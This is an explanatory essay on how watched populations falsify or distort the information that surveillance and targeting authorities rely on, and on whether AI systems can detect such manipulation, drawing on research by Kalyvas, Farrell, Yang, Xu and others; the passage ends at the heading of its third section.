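# How watched populations manipulate surveillance and targeting systems, and whether AI can detect it

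## How an authority learns about a population, and how that information goes wrong

An authority, meaning any state, army or occupying power that gathers information to control a population, gets much of that information from the population itself. Input manipulation occurs when the people being watched deliberately falsify or distort what the authority takes in. A farmer might falsely report a rival as an insurgent, an informer might sell a plot he made up, a family might keep a dead uncle on the ration list, or a fighter might leave a dummy gun where a drone will film it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can sort reports, match registers and scan camera footage in volumes that no staff of analysts could read, but it might only pass false information on faster instead of detecting it.

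House searches one morning in December 2003 in the Iraqi town of Samarra showed most of the difficulties an authority has in learning about a population. CNN's *Inside the Hunt for Iraqi Insurgents; Does Airline Security System Work?* (2003) followed Captain Todd Brown of the US Army as he searched houses identified by an informer. The first house was empty. A soldier remarked that the man who had told them where to go was also the one pointing out the doors, so they had no other source to check him against. They found nobody on their list in three houses. Brown called this kind of search a "Jerry Springer", after the American talk show whose guests fought over their private lives. He explained that somebody has stolen the informer's cow or married the girl he wanted, and the informer takes revenge by telling the Americans that the man leads al-Qaeda.

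That may not be what happened that morning. Another soldier thought the source was good and the wanted men had left town, and the reporter mentioned speculation that they had fled when more American troops arrived a few days earlier. In the last house, the soldiers found gun magazines and photographs of a man whom the women there had at first claimed not to know. They left after five hours with a handful of pictures and one detainee. Nobody established whether the informer had lied. Brown thought him "a little bit shady" but meant to keep using such people because one lead tends to produce another.

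### What an authority needs to know

Soldiers in Brown's position depend on informers because their opponents wear civilian clothes. Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist who studies violence in civil wars, calls this the identification problem in *A Theory of Irregular War I* (2006). He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few terrorists remained there, but that the government still needed half a million men because "you don't know who they are."

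An authority that cannot tell people apart can still punish them collectively, by burning a village or shooting hostages. Such violence is indiscriminate, meaning that it targets people for their group or location. Kalyvas argues that it usually backfires against any reasonably strong opponent, because a villager who obeys is then almost as likely to die as one who resists, and so has little reason to obey. Selective violence, which targets individuals for what the authority believes they have done, gives people a reason to comply, but the authority needs names to use it. After a wave of reprisals in December 1943 killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers, German commanders received orders to seize the actual perpetrator first and to use reprisals only as a second option, but they never fully carried out these orders.

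An authority wants to know who people are, where they are and what they intend. Intentions are much the hardest to learn, because conduct is a poor guide to them. Kalyvas quotes an American officer's description of a Vietnamese rice farmer who plays the outraged peasant at a communist rally at midnight, then walks to the village office in the morning to vote while a government official watches. Each side could count him as a supporter without having learned what he thought.

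### Four sources, and how people falsify each

**Volunteered tips.** A denunciation is a tip that someone volunteers to an authority, accusing a specific person. It can supply what a stranger cannot see, such as who hid a weapon or who fed the guerrillas last night, and it can be free. During a search of Aleze, north of Baghdad, a woman whispered to Iraqi soldiers that her neighbour disliked Americans and had talked about having grenades. The soldiers found nothing. According to Kalyvas, they then made a show of searching the woman's house too, so that the neighbour would not suspect her. People can manipulate an authority through denunciations by describing a personal enemy as an enemy of the authority. In his 2003 article *The Ontology of “Political Violence”*, Kalyvas reports that factions in Afghanistan accused one another of belonging to the Taliban or al-Qaeda so that American aircraft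 would bomb their rivals. He also describes a woman in Kosovo who accused a Serb of kidnapping her. US troops arrested the man, then learned that her family had been trying to force him to sell them his flat. The troops had no proof either way but concluded that the accusation was false.

**Paid informers.** An informer supplies information regularly, often for pay, and a handler can direct him to find out about particular people, places or plans. Kalyvas cites an estimate that informers inside the Irish Republican Army provided over two-thirds of all the intelligence that reached the authorities in Northern Ireland. But informers are expensive, and they are hard to recruit in contested countryside, where neighbours spot them easily. Some informers, called fabricators, also invent intelligence, usually for money, protection or influence. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents staged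 fake battles and wrote guerrilla graffiti to convince the army that rebels had infiltrated the town, so that it would leave the agents free to run an extortion racket.

**Registers.** Censuses, identity databases and ration lists record who officially exists and where they are supposed to live, but almost nothing about what they intend to do. People add ghost entries (people who do not exist or are already listed) to gain extra rations or political weight. They also stay off the lists or give false names to escape taxes and conscription.

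Passive sensing, such as cameras, phone records and drones, collects information without anyone having to volunteer a report. It is best at tracking location and movement. People counter it by hiding, putting out decoys or looking like somebody else. A Pakistani officer in Bangladesh complained that a rebel with a sub-machine gun under his arm could throw it into the field and start working like an innocent farmer. An overhead camera would have recorded him as a farmer. In 2006, before cheap drones were available, Kalyvas judged that photographs and captured documents took high technical skill to obtain, were difficult to interpret and tended to be of little use in contested areas.

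Authorities also force information out of prisoners. Many of the writers Kalyvas reviews consider torture immoral and also inefficient, because victims will confess to anything to make the pain stop. He adds that hard evidence is lacking.

### Malicious is not the same as false

A spiteful accusation can be true, although Brown's stolen cow makes it easy to assume otherwise. A denunciation is malicious if a person makes it mainly for personal motives, and false if its content is untrue, whatever the motive. A denunciation can therefore also be false without being malicious.

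The clearest case is the Norwegian village of Telavaag in the Second World War. British agents passed through it on their way in and out of the occupied country, bringing coffee and other goods. A woman there discovered that she had not received her share and told the Germans. Her information was correct, and the Germans burned the village to the ground and deported every man in it. Kalyvas, who takes the story from Norwegian historians, adds a hypothetical case of a wife who has known for years that her husband is a spy but reports him only when she finds out about his affair.

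A denunciation can also be false without being malicious, as when a loyal citizen misreads a stranger's comings and goings and reports them out of duty. Kalyvas calls denunciations made out of loyalty to a cause "political", and quotes a student who worked for the Vietcong (the communist insurgents in South Vietnam) and denounced his friends because he saw them as the enemy. Such accusations can be sincere and still be wrong. Motives also mix, and an accuser who wants a neighbour's room or land will usually present the accusation as political.

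A detection system that perfectly identified false reports would have accepted the Telavaag report, while one that screened out malicious informers would have rejected it and deprived the Germans of accurate intelligence. An authority that cares only about catching its enemies therefore has no reason to reject accurate reports because they are malicious. But the people it governs have good reason to fear malice, because private quarrels can then decide which of the guilty suffer, as well as which of the innocent.

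### Errors that nobody among the watched intended

Plenty of bad information involves no manipulation by the population. Some of it is honest error. An American officer in Iraq said the hooded locals who picked out suspects for his unit "make plenty of mistakes", but he kept them because they knew the area better than he did. Some of it is stale data, meaning reports that were true when made but no longer are. The informer's list in Samarra was stale if the soldier was right that the men had left town. Soldiers who arrive at an empty house can't tell a stale tip from a false one, which is one reason to treat their impressions of how often people lie to them with some caution.

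The authority's own officials also falsify information, perhaps to earn rewards or to give their superiors good figures. Both sides' reports counted the rice farmer who had pleased them both. The village Vietcong boasted that 90 percent of villagers had actively thrown their support to the revolution, while the village chief told his superiors that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists. Citizens and officials can also work together. In the Indian state of Punjab, according to an account that Kalyvas quotes, one party to a land or marriage dispute would file a false complaint that the other had links with terrorists. The police backed the complaint, processed the dispute as a terrorist case and claimed the reward, and their superiors protected them. A remedy aimed only at lying villagers would not stop police from backing false complaints.

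### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Whatever the cause, an error is either a false positive, where the system marks an innocent person or harmless object as a target, or a false negative, where it misses a real target. Reducing one usually increases the other. For example, soldiers who arrest people on slight suspicion will miss fewer insurgents but jail more bystanders.

The number of bystanders wrongly marked depends heavily on the base rate, the share of true cases among all the cases examined. Suppose an army screens an entire town with very few insurgents. Even if it judges nearly everyone correctly, the innocent people it marks by mistake may well outnumber the insurgents it marks, because the town has so many more innocent people. An honest tip helps because it points to a small group in which the share of insurgents is much higher than in the whole town. A false tip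 removes that advantage, so the soldiers who act on it search more or less at random while believing their search is well targeted.

The Torture Database, an online archive of documents on detention, holds a US Army file on Iraq in 2003 containing an allegation that only 20 of 650 interrogated detainees had any real intelligence value. This is not a finding, and a detainee who knew nothing useful was not necessarily innocent. The file also contains an allegation that interrogators often did not know why a prisoner was there, but no claim that false tips were the cause. Arrests on weak evidence can put many of the wrong people in jail even when nobody has lied.

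False positives leave traces, such as released prisoners and angry relatives, but a false negative may never come to light. Kalyvas concludes that nobody can estimate the proportions of the two, though he finds that armed groups often prefer to err on the side of false positives. "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly" was a slogan among some Vietnamese insurgents. In 2003 the Colombian government arrested seventy-four people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá based on a single denunciation from a man whom many locals accused of malice.

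An authority can cross-check a report against other sources, but this helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. During his fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas looked into the rebels' killing of a village mayor. The accuser was probably the brother of a woman the mayor had falsely promised to marry. The mayor also met often with the occupation authorities, as his office required, and this may have decided the case against him. Anyone who checked the accusation against his known movements would have found support for it, but those meetings were very weak evidence because every mayor in an occupied country has them.

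### What AI might change

One view is that AI systems will be misled too, because they work from reports and records that people have already falsified. Another is that sensors and cross-checking can remove most of the false information, because a person who can deceive a policeman will struggle to fake what a camera, a phone record and a register show all at once. A third is that an authority can manage with false information, because people who believe they are being watched tend to obey whether or not the authority has the facts right. Which view is correct depends on how many tips are false, whether people can mislead sensors, whether they can pad registers, whether software can detect falsehoods, and whether the officials in charge want them detected.

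## The view that AI systems will inherit corrupted information

People who expect AI to inherit false information argue that software will reproduce the gaps and lies in whatever a population chooses to supply. Kalyvas worked out the human side of this argument in the most detail, in a book that is not about AI, and later writers extended the argument to software.

### Accusations need two parties

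Kalyvas treats selective violence as something that armed groups and civilians produce jointly. The group has guns and wants to deter defection, Kalyvas's word for collaborating with the other side. A villager can name defectors, or claim to, but usually won't kill anybody herself. She may also want to deter defection, or she may just want to get rid of a rival. Killings happen when they serve both the group's aim and the villager's. "If there had not been denouncers, there would not have been assassins," a Spanish woman said of a murder in the town of Zamora during the Spanish Civil War.

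People in any village have plenty of reasons to denounce somebody, but Kalyvas argues that fear of retaliation deters them. The victim's family can report the accuser to the other side, which he calls counterdenunciation. One Greek villager told him why he had never reported the leftist neighbours who caused his uncle's death: "There were partisans roaming around the village."

### When villagers talk and when they keep quiet

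Kalyvas models this fear as a calculation. A villager gains x if her side kills a rival she has denounced, and loses y if the rival's family then gets her killed. She values her own life more than the rival's death, so y is larger than x. If q is the chance of retaliation, a successful denunciation is worth x − qy to her, and she will denounce him only when q is smaller than x/y. In Kalyvas's simulation, x is 33 and y is 100, so the villager talks when the chance of retaliation is below about a third. That chance falls as her own side gains control of the village, because the rival's family then has nobody to turn to who could reach her.

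He divides a country at war into five zones by who controls them:

| Zone | Control | Denunciations | Selective violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, fully | Safe to make, but mostly false and soon ignored | Little or none |
| 2 | Government, mostly | Many, to the government | By the government |
| 3 | Equal | Almost none | Little or none |
| 4 | Insurgents, mostly | Many, to the insurgents | By the insurgents |
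| 5 | Insurgents, fully | Safe to make, but mostly false and soon ignored | Little or none |

In zone 3 neither side can protect its supporters. Each villager expects to be killed if she accuses someone, so everyone stays silent. Kalyvas compares this to mutually assured destruction between nuclear rivals. In zone 2 the government can protect most accusers, and enough people still work for the insurgents to make an accusation believable.

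Zone 1 produces few accusations in the long run, even though it is the safest place to denounce a neighbour and the fear calculation alone predicts plenty. The insurgents are absent, so hardly anyone is working for them, and the government knows that most of the accusations it hears are probably false. It stops acting on them, so villagers can't use them to get rid of their enemies, and after a few rounds the accusations stop.

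This has implications for software, though Kalyvas did not draw them. The number of tips depends on how much protection an authority can offer, and only loosely on how many enemies it has. In zone 3, people collaborate with both sides at high rates but denounce hardly anyone, so a system that mapped danger by counting tips would show the area as calm. In the villager's calculation, she also gains x from her rival's removal whether or not he is a rebel, and the only check on false accusations is the authority's guess about how many enemies are around.

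Decent evidence supports part of the model. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) describes a test using the Hamlet Evaluation System, data that the US military collected on Vietnamese villages. As the model predicts, selective violence by the Vietcong was much more common in hamlets that they mostly controlled than in hamlets that they fully controlled, that both sides contested or that the government held. The test doesn't directly show who denounced whom, because accusers hide, and the model's explanation for the pattern is harder to check than the pattern itself.

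### Information that does not come from neighbours

In the same 2012 article, Kalyvas concedes that researchers can drop the assumption that information comes only, or even mainly, from civilian denunciations, and he reviews three studies that led him to this view.

Gonzalo Vargas studied the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas. The paramilitaries picked out individuals even in districts that the guerrillas nearly controlled, where, under the model, nobody should have dared to talk to them. They got the names mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi also found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas of the West Bank and Gaza that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attributed this to the great difference in power between the two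 sides and the quality of Israel's information. Rex Douglass found that the government's selective violence in Vietnam fell disproportionately on contested and partly rebel-held areas. He argued that a credible threat of random violence could push civilians into giving up names.

An authority with overwhelming resources can get around the silence of zone 3. This matters for AI because such authorities are likely to be the ones that can afford the best systems. But in two of the three studies, the authority replaced one human source with another. A guerrilla who has just surrendered has strong reasons to please his new employers, and a villager who fears that soldiers will shell her house if she stays silent has a reason to name somebody even if she knows nothing. The studies therefore weaken Kalyvas's prediction about where information will be scarce, but they do much less to show that the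 information is true.

### Anonymous reporting

A tip line or a phone app might also end villagers' silence, since nobody can take revenge on an accuser they can't identify. In the model, anonymity pushes q towards zero, so x − qy is positive for every villager in every zone. Kalyvas had set aside the case in which both sides of a village denounce each other, because it requires two organisations that can both protect their friends in the same place. Anonymity would protect everybody at once, so villagers in zone 3, who otherwise stay silent, could make many accusations.

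Some anonymous tips would be true. Kalyvas quotes an account from Northern Ireland of a widow who saw her husband's killers every day and could say nothing, because her family lived in the area. She could have used an anonymous line, but people with grudges could also have used it to make false accusations. Kalyvas says that authorities dislike total anonymity for this reason, and he cites a historian of the Spanish Inquisition who called it "an open invitation to perjury and malicious testimony." Anonymity also makes false accusers harder to punish. The German army in the occupied Soviet Union imprisoned some false accusers and ordered public whippings for others, which it could do only because it knew who they were.

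It is unclear whether the share of false tips would rise or fall. A lower risk brings in people with less at stake, including both dutiful citizens and people with petty quarrels. An app may also conceal informers' identities less well than advertised. In one Greek village, a hooded informer came with the Germans to point out resistance members, and so many villagers recognised him that he had to take the hood off. If only three people knew where a rifle was buried, the owner's family will have a good idea from the tip itself who sent it.

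### How a system learns from pretence

*Spirals of Delusion*, by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), considers whole populations and the software that learns from them, rather than the individual accusations of Kalyvas's villagers. It disputes the historian Yuval Harari's argument that AI would let dictators turn the concentration of information from a weakness into an advantage. Farrell (2023) restated the objection in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*: "garbage in most definitely leads to garbage out." Authoritarian governments struggle to produce good data, partly because officials manipulate the figures, and machine learning adds a further problem because its biases perpetuate themselves.

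Suppose a factory stops paying its workers, and they complain online about unpaid wages. The police detain a few of them. The rest keep complaining, but now they joke that they are "waiting for rain." Engineers train a system on the year's posts, with complaints about wages labelled as dangerous and remarks about rain labelled as harmless. The system flags very few posts because hardly anyone mentions wages any more, and officials take the low count as a sign that the town has calmed down. The police question the few people whose posts were flagged, including a man who was only asking his brother about a pay slip, and he and his friends learn to avoid the subject. The system also labels thousands of jokes about rain as harmless, and the engineers use those labels to train the next version, which therefore has fewer open complaints to learn from and more coded complaints labelled as harmless.

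The people in the town were trying to stay out of jail, not to corrupt a database. In an open society, a journalist or an opposition politician might point out that the workers are furious. Farrell's argument in *Spirals of Delusion* depends heavily on the claim that such criticism has far fewer ways to reach authoritarian regimes, so errors that a democracy might correct keep getting worse.

An authority could have staff read a random sample of the posts that the system passed, and a local reader would probably get the joke. Farrell also notes that authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls and petition systems whose results only officials see, because they know that people hide what they think. He later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", and someone still needs to measure the loop it proposes.

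### Testing censorship software

*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports a survey of 523 Chinese social media users in which 90.4 percent admitted to censoring themselves at least somewhat. Some did so to keep their posts from disappearing, and some to avoid a police summons.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has done the most direct work on how this affects AI. In an early study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks but does not censor. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom, collective action and Chinese historical events,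 which showed that embeddings can reflect censors' choices through the training text alone.

Yang then studied AI used for censorship. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a real political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. He then used simulations to see what would make such a system more accurate. Adding more posts from censored platforms barely improved accuracy, while adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write more freely, improved it significantly. Farrell does not give figures for either effect.

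In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a 2025 conference abstract, Yang reports that AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". A classifier needs examples of what it should catch, and repression removes those examples. In a crisis, people say things they had kept to themselves for years, which the system has had little chance to learn to recognize. More data doesn't help much, because another ten million careful posts contain as little open dissent as the first ten million.

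The finding about Twitter is a problem for the view that Yang's work supports, because if uncensored text from abroad repairs much of the damage, a government can import it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, replies that this works only partly, because coded speech on Weibo or WeChat may not resemble anything on Western platforms. The joke about rain, for example, would not appear on Twitter if only the people in that town made it.

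Large language models make the imported data easier to get, since many have already learned from text written all over the world. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could find political dissent at scale after seeing only a few training examples. A shortage of examples would therefore hinder them less, but somebody would still have to supply the right few, and a censor who has never heard of the joke can't do that.

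Yang's evidence also covers only part of the problem. It concerns censorship, where the main damage comes from silence, and does not measure what happens when people feed a system false accusations, which is the danger in Kalyvas's villages. Yang does not claim that AI is useless to dictators. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, he describes authoritarian politics as both enhancing and constraining its use for repression.

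### China's human informers

Pei (2023), a political scientist, argues in *The Sentinel State* that Chinese surveillance is above all labour-intensive and that software has not replaced informers there, though China would be a likely place for it to do so. In a radio discussion of the book with Pei, WBUR (2024) put the number of citizen informers at 16 million, or roughly one Chinese person in ninety. The police's domestic security branch is much smaller, with about 100,000 agents by Pei's estimate (The Diplomat, 2024). The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller country, and China would need 8.4 million to match that ratio.

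Pei's explanation is that technology and informers collect different information. He told the China Leadership Monitor that high-tech surveillance is mainly limited to what people do in public. He added that governments that buy Chinese equipment will get better at surveillance but won't reach China's level, because they can't import the Communist Party and its hold over the informers it recruits, most of whom are volunteers.

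This is good evidence that a technically advanced authority still depends on what people choose to tell it, but not that they lie to it. Pei considers the system effective, and in an interview with the China Media Project he said human intelligence works best combined with technology. Kalyvas's prediction that most denunciations are false under full control doesn't easily apply to China either, because it concerns accusations of helping a rival army, and China has no rival army on its territory. Kalyvas also thinks authoritarian regimes tend to put more effort into screening denunciations than the sides in a civil war do.

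### Rare enemies and changing behaviour

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the broadest recent case for this view in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They write that systems trained on a fearful population learn from signals that are "evasive, censored, and strategically manipulated", and argue that better AI will not solve the problem.

One of their reasons is the low base rate of real threats. If a system is 99 percent accurate and ten people in a population of a million are real threats, it will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. They overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the false positive rate fell to 1 in 10,000, the system would flag about 100 innocent people alongside the ten threats,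 and a police force could check them all in a week or two. Whether the rate can fall that far depends on the quality of the data, so the base-rate argument depends on evidence like Yang's.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's other main reason is that people change their behaviour once they learn what a system detects. They leave their phones at home, switch to private chats or invent new slang, and a model trained on last month's behaviour gets worse at predicting this month's. An authority can retrain the model, but people can adapt again, and this cycle has no obvious end. They support this with cases such as masked protesters in Hong Kong and women in Iran who kept defying the dress code in front of street cameras. These cases show that surveillance did not stop resistance, but they are weaker evidence that the cameras collected wrong information, since a camera can correctly record a bare head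 without making the woman cover it.

They also concede that AI does well at recognising people already on file, filtering content with predictable cues and sorting leads for human reviewers. They doubt that it can find unknown enemies among millions of ordinary people.

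## The view that sensors and cross-checking can remove most of the corruption

In October 1969 the *Congressional Record* printed *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, a speech by General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam until the previous year. He recalled that early in the war his troops had plenty of firepower and helicopters but were poor at finding the enemy, so more and more of the infantry ended up searching. Encouraged by sensors the army was already using in Vietnam, he predicted that within ten years sensors and computers would find enemy forces on the battlefield "almost instantaneously".

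People who think AI can remove most false information similarly hope that an authority able to see what people do will not need to believe what they say. But locating a man on a jungle trail doesn't establish that he is an enemy, and most of the problems with this view come from that limitation.

### Lying to many records at once

The argument has three steps. Passive sensing records what people do without asking them. A lie that has to agree with many independent records takes far more effort than a lie told to one officer. AI makes it practical to read and compare all of those records.

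Kalyvas predicted that people would stay silent in villages where neither side can protect its supporters. Passive sensing gets around this because phone masts log nearby phones whether or not anyone dares to talk, at least while the authority can still get data from the phone company. Personal grudges also don't affect what is logged. The political scientist Xu (2020) suggests in a footnote to *To Repress or to Co-opt* that digital surveillance may be more accurate than human agents where those agents are subjective or even malicious towards innocent people. Xu does not test this, though much of the case for sensors depends on it.

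Police who can check a story against many records are harder to deceive than an officer who has only the suspect's word. Suppose a man goes to a banned meeting in the next town on Tuesday evening and later tells the police that he stayed at home. If the officer can't check this, the man only has to lie convincingly. If the police can see phone, payment, travel and camera records, he has to leave his phone at home, and because he usually sends messages until midnight, his sister has to send some for him. He can't take the train because the ticket office scans identity cards, so he needs a lift from a driver who avoids the cameras that read number plates. He has to pay cash for his dinner. Everyone else at the meeting must be as careful, because one guest's phone could lead the police to the address and then to the cameras outside it. He also has to arrange all this in advance, because the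 records are made during the evening, whereas he could make up a lie when the officer questioned him.

The records are an even greater obstacle to somebody who wants to frame a neighbour. If she tells the police that he was at the meeting, his phone and bar bill may place him elsewhere, and she controls neither. Captain Brown in Samarra could have used such records too. If the wanted men's phones had been in those houses until a few days before the search, he would have had good reason to think the tip was stale rather than false. But records can only test accusations that mention something a sensor can record, such as a time and a place. The woman in Aleze told soldiers that her neighbour had talked of grenades, which phone location records could not confirm or refute.

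The records also have to be independent. Xu describes the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police began building around 2001. It links a database of residents' photographs, identity numbers and addresses to scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. A man who travels on his cousin's identity card therefore puts the same error into his ticket, his hotel booking and his internet session, and the three records match. A camera with facial recognition is valuable because it doesn't depend on the card.

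Until recently nobody could have compared so many records for a whole population. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Harari (2018) argues that centralised states such as the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States in large part because they gathered information in one place, where nobody could process it fast enough. AI can process it, and Harari adds that machine learning works better with more data, so a state that puts a billion people's records in one database might gain an advantage over states that respect privacy.

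Harari's main example is a government that makes every citizen have their DNA sequenced. It fits his argument well because people can't alter their genes to please an official. The argument works poorly for social media posts, as Yang's work on censored platforms showed. His claim about scale is therefore most convincing for data that people under surveillance can't easily shape, which includes much of what sensors collect but less of what people write.

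### Surveillance and arrests in Chinese counties

Xu's article also offers statistical evidence that digital surveillance helps a government act against individual opponents. In its theory, a dictator faces two kinds of opponent. Radicals strongly dislike the regime and are likely to organise protests, while moderates dislike it less and matter mainly if they join in. The dictator can jail the radicals, which is fairly cheap if he knows who they are, or pay for welfare and public services that keep the moderates at home, which costs more but doesn't require him to identify anyone. Both kinds of opponent hide their opinions, so a poorly informed dictator spends money on services. Surveillance makes radicals easier to identify, so it should lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

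Xu tested this on the Golden Shield. About 40 prefectures (administrative areas that each contain several counties) had finished its first phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, so that lasting differences between them would not distort the result, and estimated that counties in the early prefectures later spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which accounts for the previous year's spending, gave 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The cost of the equipment does not explain the increase, because the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield and the county budgets leave it out.

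The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. Pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, and the average for all counties was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. That is about one extra prisoner per county every ten years, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilot counties. Before the cameras arrived, arrests in the last and largest wave of pilot counties had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the rise.

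As the theory predicts, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. The shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so moving money between the two budgets would not explain all of it.

This evidence is weak on the question of corrupted information mainly because it counts arrests without measuring how many of the people arrested were really opponents. If the cameras had led the police to twice as many harmless people, arrests would also have doubled. Xu partly answers this objection by showing that about 82 percent of the detentions in the data were for political offences such as association and speech, and that most of the people detained for online activity had used the internet to mobilise others against the regime. That makes mass error less likely. But the database relies on lists compiled by human rights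 organisations, which may hear about a known activist more readily than about a bystander detained by mistake.

Later accounts describe more ambitious systems. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, says that facial recognition, movement tracking and predictive policing have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, China, the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. This is close to the system described in the three-step argument, with many records on each person and software to compare them. But a system could give high risk scores to thousands of harmless people and still make it very hard for anyone to organise, so its effect on dissidents does not prove that it is accurate.

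### Replacing people who might lie or refuse

AI might also make an authority's information more accurate by reducing the number of people the authority relies on. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, argues that AI costs rulers substantially less than traditional surveillance and helps them with "principal-agent loyalty problems". These problems arise because rulers rely on people with their own aims, such as fabricators, or the police in Punjab who backed false complaints for rewards. Rewards do not influence software that analyzes camera footage. Governments have applied the same reasoning to their own officials by installing automatic pollution monitors.

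Xu adds that a large bureaucracy of human watchers can threaten the dictator who built it. Digital surveillance needs fewer watchers, and it lets him arrest organisers before a protest grows so large that only soldiers can stop it. Xu therefore expects surveillance to make rulers less dependent on their armies, and so less vulnerable to military coups. Harari makes a similar point about the occupied West Bank, where he says Israel monitors calls, posts and travel so closely that it needs surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million Palestinians.

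China, however, still relies on people as well as cameras. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how digital technology has merged with grassroots organisations, which agrees with Pei's account of millions of citizen informers. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that staff are hard to remove partly because somebody has to weed out the many false alarms. But alarms pile up while they wait for a human check, and the authority loses much of the speed that made the software attractive.

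The remaining staff can also override the system. During the covid pandemic, a colour-coded health status determined whether people in China could travel. In 2022 depositors in Henan province wanted to protest about a banking scandal, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them away. Measuring the depositors' exposure to the virus more accurately would not have prevented this, because an official could change the result.

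Iran's government also had to rely on armed men, even with digital surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that millions of Iranians protested in the streets in January 2026, in all 31 provinces, despite the government's AI-driven cameras. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Xu expects surveillance to make such violence less necessary. Iran is a weak test of that claim, because the government installed the cameras to find women without headscarves rather than people organising a revolt. The case still suggests that the survival of a government with advanced surveillance may depend on whether its gunmen obey.

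### What sensors miss

Sensors are much better at recording where people go and whom they meet than at recording what they want. If two men's phones are in the same café every Thursday evening, the men might be plotting or playing chess, and another year of location data may not show which.

Harari describes an arrest that shows how accurate records can still mislead. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself at work beside a bulldozer, with "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software misread one word and translated the greeting as "Hurt them". Israeli security forces suspected that he planned to run people over and arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake. Nobody had lied, and the photograph was genuine. But the bulldozer appeared to support the mistranslation, just as the Greek mayor's meetings with the occupiers appeared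 to support the accusation against him. The photograph made the error more convincing because the officers interpreted both the image and the translation with the same suspicion in mind.

Harari also imagines sensors that could detect loyalty directly. North Koreans might have to wear bracelets that record their blood pressure and brain activity, and the government would send people to a camp if they reacted angrily to a picture of Kim Jong Un. But fear of the camp may also raise blood pressure, so the bracelets would have to distinguish anger from fear in people who have good reason to feel both.

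Governments sometimes obtain reliable records of political opinion. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed their names to officials in a computer program called Maisanta. Xu cites research finding that the earnings of voters identified as Chávez's opponents then fell by 5 percent. The list was useful because these voters had recorded their opposition themselves, but anyone who saw what happened to them had a good reason not to do the same.

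Without records like these, the authority has to decide whom to watch by other means, and false reports can influence that decision. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the Golden Shield alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. The system only has to detect the ticket purchase, which it does well, but someone must first put the petitioner on the blacklist. If an official adds a woman because he believes a neighbour's false story, the system will track her just as accurately, and every alert will seem to confirm that she needs watching.

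People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. In a talk abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reports that digital and in-person surveillance both deter people from taking part in politics, based on experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. That suits a ruler who only wants quiet streets, but it makes his opponents harder to identify. An opponent who stays at home out of fear leaves much the same phone and camera records as a contented supporter, so a ruler with accurate records could still wrongly conclude that both are loyal.

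Xu acknowledges that arrests may worsen the ruler's information in the long run by teaching people to hide their views, and suggests that rulers can limit this by publicising a few arrests as a warning while keeping quiet about most others and about their surveillance methods. In the county data, the gap in arrests between the pilot counties and the others had closed by 2017, which could be a sign of hiding. Xu writes that either the police had already jailed most of the dissidents or people had learned to avoid surveillance, and that the data can't show which explanation is right. A third possibility is that other counties had installed their own cameras, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the system to the rest of the country.

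Fear of cameras may not last, either. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, using Chinese evidence, that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If people also grew less cautious about politics, sensors would record more of what opponents really do, but the cameras would deter fewer of them.

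## The view that an authority can rule with false information

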